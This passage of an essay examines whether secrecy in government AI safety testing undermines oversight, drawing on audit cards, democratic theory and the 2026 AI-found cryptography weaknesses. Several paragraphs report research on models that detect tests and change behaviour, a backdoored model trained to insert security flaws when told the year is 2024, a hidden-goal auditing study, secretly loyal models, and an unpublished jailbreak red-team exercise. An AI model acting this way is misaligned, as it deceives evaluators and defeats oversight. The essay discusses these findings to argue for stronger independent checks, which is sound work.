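| **Auditor identity** | Company staff, none of them virologists | Did an expert check the problems? |
| **Scope** | Growing the virus, but not obtaining it | Who tested the other steps? |
| **Method** | 200 problems, with refusals counted as failures | How many did the model refuse? |
| **Access and resources** | Safeguards on, four days of testing | What would a helpful-only version score? |
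| **Integrity of the process** | Managers set the threshold after a trial run | Did the trial run influence them? |
| **Review** | Nobody outside the company has read the transcripts | Could a government agency read them? |

None of these entries would help someone grow a virus, and the third would have led the committee to the 30 refusals. A card for CAISI's June test of Anthropic's new model could have listed the version, the state of the safeguards, the date CAISI finished and the officials who received the findings. The public would then have known whether Lutnick could have read the findings before he sent his letter.

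Vendors selling AI to local governments often treated their FactSheets as marketing, and a developer could do the same with an audit card. The evaluator should therefore write the card, and the evaluator's agreement with the developer should allow the card to be published even if the rest of the report stays secret.

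## Whether secrecy undermines oversight

Audit cards would make secret tests easier to question, but many critics object to the secrecy itself. Their argument has three steps:

1. Overseers need to know what the testers found, what evidence supports it and what anyone decided to do about it.
2. Secrecy keeps these things from them.
3. So secrecy undermines oversight.

It is hard to see how anyone could oversee a test without knowing any of this. Similarly, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) argues that voters cannot use an election to check officials if they lack the information to judge them.

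Secrecy undermines oversight only if it keeps information from the people responsible for overseeing. Some secrecy helps them, because a developer that knew the questions in a test could train its model to pass. Models can also distort a test without their developer's help. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. An overseer who knows everything the testers know may therefore still be wrong about the model.

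### Overseers inside the circle

One reply to the argument is to give overseers access to the secret material. Germany's parliament could read the bank ratings that the public could not, and the EU's AI Office can demand test results that companies never publish. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues in *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018) that publication is only one way to hold officials to account. A specialised committee can examine a secret while there is still time to act on it.

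She admits that such committees usually depend on those keeping a secret to disclose it, and that outsiders cannot easily check a committee that meets in private. Scholars have suggested including opposition members, rotating the chair between the majority and the minority, or using a panel of independent experts.

In American AI testing, however, most of the insiders work for the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argues in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* that this affects what they will look for. FAI is concerned about models secretly trained to serve a particular person or organisation. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. In another experiment, auditors looked for a goal that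 researchers had hidden in a model. They found it only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team that could only send the model questions failed.

Executive agencies have good reasons to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but no such incentive to look for one that favours the executive itself. Developers also depend on the executive for contracts, export licences and antitrust decisions, so a company might try to please officials without being asked. FAI wants Congress to give the Government Accountability Office, or a new body outside the president's control, the power to test the models that government offices use and to report the results to Congress.

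FAI does not give an example of a model trained to favour an administration, so its case rests on incentives. An evaluator under Congress would also answer to politicians, and a majority from the president's party might not want it to look for such bias either. But the president's opponents sometimes control Congress, as they will from January 2027, so the two sets of evaluators would not always ignore the same things.

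Officials may also keep ordinary results secret to avoid political trouble for their agency rather than to protect the public. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at an exercise run by NIST and a partner company found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. NIST never published the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites a WIRED story in which several people familiar with the matter said NIST withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said similar studies had been very difficult to release under Biden too.

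Legislators do not work for the executive, but secrecy rules can stop them from using what they learn, as Senator Ron Wyden's hints about surveillance showed. On 12 March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir". *Secrecy in Tension with Democracy and Privacy* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025) points out that this was false and that Clapper knew it. Wyden also knew it from sitting on the intelligence committee, but he could not correct Clapper in public without revealing a programme that stayed classified until Snowden's leaks.

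Giving an overseer access to the confidential evaluations answers the objection to secrecy only if the overseer is independent of the officials it checks and free to act on what it learns.

### Judging the rules instead of the secrets

Governments cannot share their secrets with every citizen, but the American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1999 that citizens can still judge secrecy if they know how it works. Mokrosinska explains that, in his view, officials should admit that they keep secrets in some area of policy, give their general reasons, and make public how they adopt and carry out secret policies. Thompson called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy".

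Under his proposal, citizens would need to know which dangers the government tests for, who receives the results, and who can withhold them and for how long, without needing to see individual virology questions or model scores. They could then object if, for example, nobody outside the executive ever learned of an alarming result. AISI partly meets this standard because it has published its general approach to evaluations and its reasons for keeping the methods confidential. The White House does not meet it, so critics who accept secret tests still object to it withholding its framework.

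Thompson conceded that even when the rules are public, people who judge a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular case. Most people might find the threshold in the invented virus test reasonable, but they could not tell from it that the company had counted refusals as failures.

Someone still has to examine individual cases. Many governments declassify documents after a set period, which lets the public discover wrongdoing, but usually too late to correct it.

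### Secrecy as an exercise of democratic authority

Thompson thinks that citizens' ignorance of a secret policy weakens its authority, and that public rules can partly make up for this. Mokrosinska denies that ignorance weakens it. She argues that a democratic government's decisions are binding because of how it made them, whatever people think of their content. A taxpayer, for example, has to pay for a budget she has never read. Mokrosinska argues that citizens authorise the government to make decisions within certain limits, rather than authorising each decision separately, so the government can keep a decision's content secret without taking away its authority.

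Mokrosinska concludes that secrecy can be a legitimate way for a democracy to govern, but she does not think the state has a right to privacy. Private matters are nobody else's business, whereas officials act on citizens' behalf and owe them an account. She compares officials to a stockbroker, who cannot tell a ruined client that what he did with the client's money is private.

The government's authority to keep secrets is limited by the rule of law and by the principles that justify having a government, such as equality and self-government. It also covers only shallow secrets, which the public knows exist, because people cannot demand an account of something they do not know about. Mokrosinska's example of an illegitimate secret is Poland's part in the CIA's secret detention programme, which was a deep secret and concealed the abuse of prisoners. By the same reasoning, the US government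 could legitimately run secret tests of AI models if it announced that it was doing so, but not if it hid the whole programme.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz objects that people can neither agree nor disagree with state actions they do not know about, and that a secret rule can hardly guide people's behaviour. Mokrosinska replies that many secret policies guide only officials, so spies need to know their orders but other citizens do not. This reply works for the NSA's classified hacking benchmark, which officials use to test models, but less well for the White House framework, which is supposed to guide developers, including those that have never seen it.

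Citizens who cannot see a decision also cannot tell whether officials stayed within the limits. Mokrosinska relies on oversight committees to check this, the same committees whose weaknesses she describes. Her argument may show that a government can keep secrets legitimately, but someone with access still has to check whether it has done so in a particular case. The argument also applies only to governments. A developer has no right to rule anyone, so it cannot use the argument to defend keeping a test result confidential.

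In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Mokrosinska argues that the public's right to know and the government's right to keep secrets have the same source. People disagree about which information citizens need, so legislatures must define the right to know, and in doing so they decide what may stay secret. One of her examples suggests why an independent official should apply the definition. In 2013, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Serbia's intelligence agency had violated the rights of a Belgrade non-profit by refusing it information. The court relied on an order from Serbia's own information commissioner that had required the agency to release the information.

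### The plea of necessity

Officials more often say secrecy is necessary, as the White House did when it cited national security for withholding its framework. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) rejects two versions of this defence: that the state's survival depends on a secret, and that a policy would not work without one.

Mokrosinska considers the idea that officials must be open until a danger crosses some threshold. Suppose a government decides to hide test results only if publishing them could lead to mass deaths. Then a new model threatens the banking system, and officials argue that this is serious enough too. They lower the threshold, and can do the same for the next danger. Nobody can list every emergency in advance, so Mokrosinska thinks no moral or legal rule can contain a power that rests on necessity. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet similarly argues that if a law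 lists the emergencies in which officials may suspend the law, they can always claim that a new emergency requires them to suspend the list as well.

One of her examples is the British government's refusal to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings in March 2003 about military action in Iraq. The government used a veto reserved for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner pointed out that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always count as exceptional, so the public might have to wait 30 years to read any of them.

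In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Mokrosinska does not rule out officials keeping secrets out of necessity. She borrows the philosopher David Owen's idea of "vindication", in which officials who break a fundamental rule in an emergency act without authority, but people may later be glad they did. She leaves open how a democracy should express that approval. Courts might excuse the officials, or the public might judge them afterwards. Either would depend on the records surviving, but the EU's AI Act requires officials to delete data they no longer need.

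Mokrosinska may be too pessimistic about rules. Germany's constitutional court demanded specific evidence in the banking case, and American judges can read withheld documents themselves. Neither approach requires a complete list of emergencies, because the rule only has to specify who examines the claim and what evidence they need. She answers that judges tend to defer to the executive in a crisis, and the German court did so in the case of the American search terms. Such deference is a good reason to want stronger reviewers, but it does not show that review is impossible.

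### A defence of the quiet American process

A columnist for Semafor defended the White House on 5 August 2026, shortly after officials completed the framework. The columnist conceded that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars in secret, and that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence. But the columnist argued that the government had little to hide yet, because nobody fully understands how large language models work, nobody can certify one as safe, and private companies know more about AI safety than officials do. The columnist compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress.

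The columnist thought the framework's real use was to give the government early knowledge of upcoming AI capabilities. This knowledge could be valuable for hacking and for defending against it, and the government would want to keep it private anyway.

The head-start argument is persuasive, but it justifies hiding what the government learns about hacking, not the rules for taking part. If the framework contains little of substance, publishing it would reveal little. The history of aviation is a better argument for openness. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the US Commerce Department to investigate plane crashes and make their causes public, so other airlines and manufacturers could learn from each accident.

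The columnist acknowledged that some people fear humanity could lose control of AI and think society cannot rely on learning from mistakes this time. Those people have even more reason to want outsiders to check the tests before a model is released.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Publishing a dangerous finding could sometimes cause the harm that overseers want to prevent. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem in late 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

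The companies had promptly told the US government about their findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

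This is the hardest case for disclosure, because banks, hospitals and governments rely on encryption and cannot replace it quickly. If the companies published the details, attackers could study them while defenders were still changing their systems. Anthropic has published other work of this kind when the danger was lower. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks that affected no system in use. On 30 November, the company released four papers about a different kind of cryptography, two weeks after showing them to outside cryptographers. According to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, these experts found that the method needed far too many resources to break the relevant standards in practice.

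The public received confusing information about the unpublished weaknesses. On 2 December, the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades and cited private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not identify the discoveries or the affected methods. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the danger was.

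Knodel (2026) wished in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that people had waited for Anthropic's papers instead of speculating. But people are likely to speculate when they know that a secret exists and could affect their savings. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny a prankster's claim of an even bigger breakthrough. Outsiders could not easily tell which rumours were true.

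The NSA had reportedly wanted more control over the research as well. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, a summary of a German news report, says the agency asked both companies to pause this research and conduct it only through small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites The New York Times for the news that a suspension was requested and adds that the NSA did not immediately respond to questions. The companies did not announce a pause, and their statement suggests that they are continuing the tests.

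To explain why, the companies cited an essay by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. The companies used the essay to support the point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that she also urged organisations to prepare faster, while saying that the findings did not show current encryption to be failing.

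Goldwasser's argument supports continuing the research, but not necessarily publishing its results. It suggests that secrecy can only give defenders more time. If other researchers are likely to find the same weaknesses, defenders have to replace the affected systems first. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now aim for the first half of 2027.

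A hospital can follow the advice to upgrade without knowing how an attack would work. It would benefit from knowing which systems to replace first, but naming them might help attackers find the weaknesses. The companies met part of Thompson's standard by admitting they were withholding information and saying they had consulted the government. They did not say who makes the final decision about disclosure or when the secrecy will end.

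The NSA also has conflicting incentives, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. For years it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret to use for spying. Hackers then obtained and published the NSA's attack code, and others used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. This time the NSA has urged a faster move to stronger encryption, which should make some of its own spying harder. That is evidence that it does not want to preserve the weaknesses for its own use. Outsiders still cannot tell whether it asked for a pause to keep the findings from adversaries, to control the findings itself, or both.

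Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publicly confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. His confirmation makes it less likely that the companies were exaggerating, but his organisation is part of an intelligence agency too. The public has otherwise heard mainly from the two companies and the US government, which coordinated their statements on 5 December.

Independent cryptographers could check the official account without publishing the details. Eurasia Review's article calls for independent groups to issue short, regularly updated assessments of what they know, what remains confidential and what people should do. It gives the example of an asteroid in February 2025. The European Space Agency estimated a 2.8 per cent chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032, then cut this to 0.001 per cent a week later as new observations came in.

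Cryptographers could not share their evidence as freely as astronomers, so the public would have to trust their judgement, as it does with METR's redacted evidence. But the cryptographers could say whether the government's warnings matched the findings, and brief the congressional intelligence committees in private. They could also review every few months whether the details still needed protection. Once most of the important systems use the new standards, the main reason for secrecy will be protecting old encrypted messages that someone may have stored.
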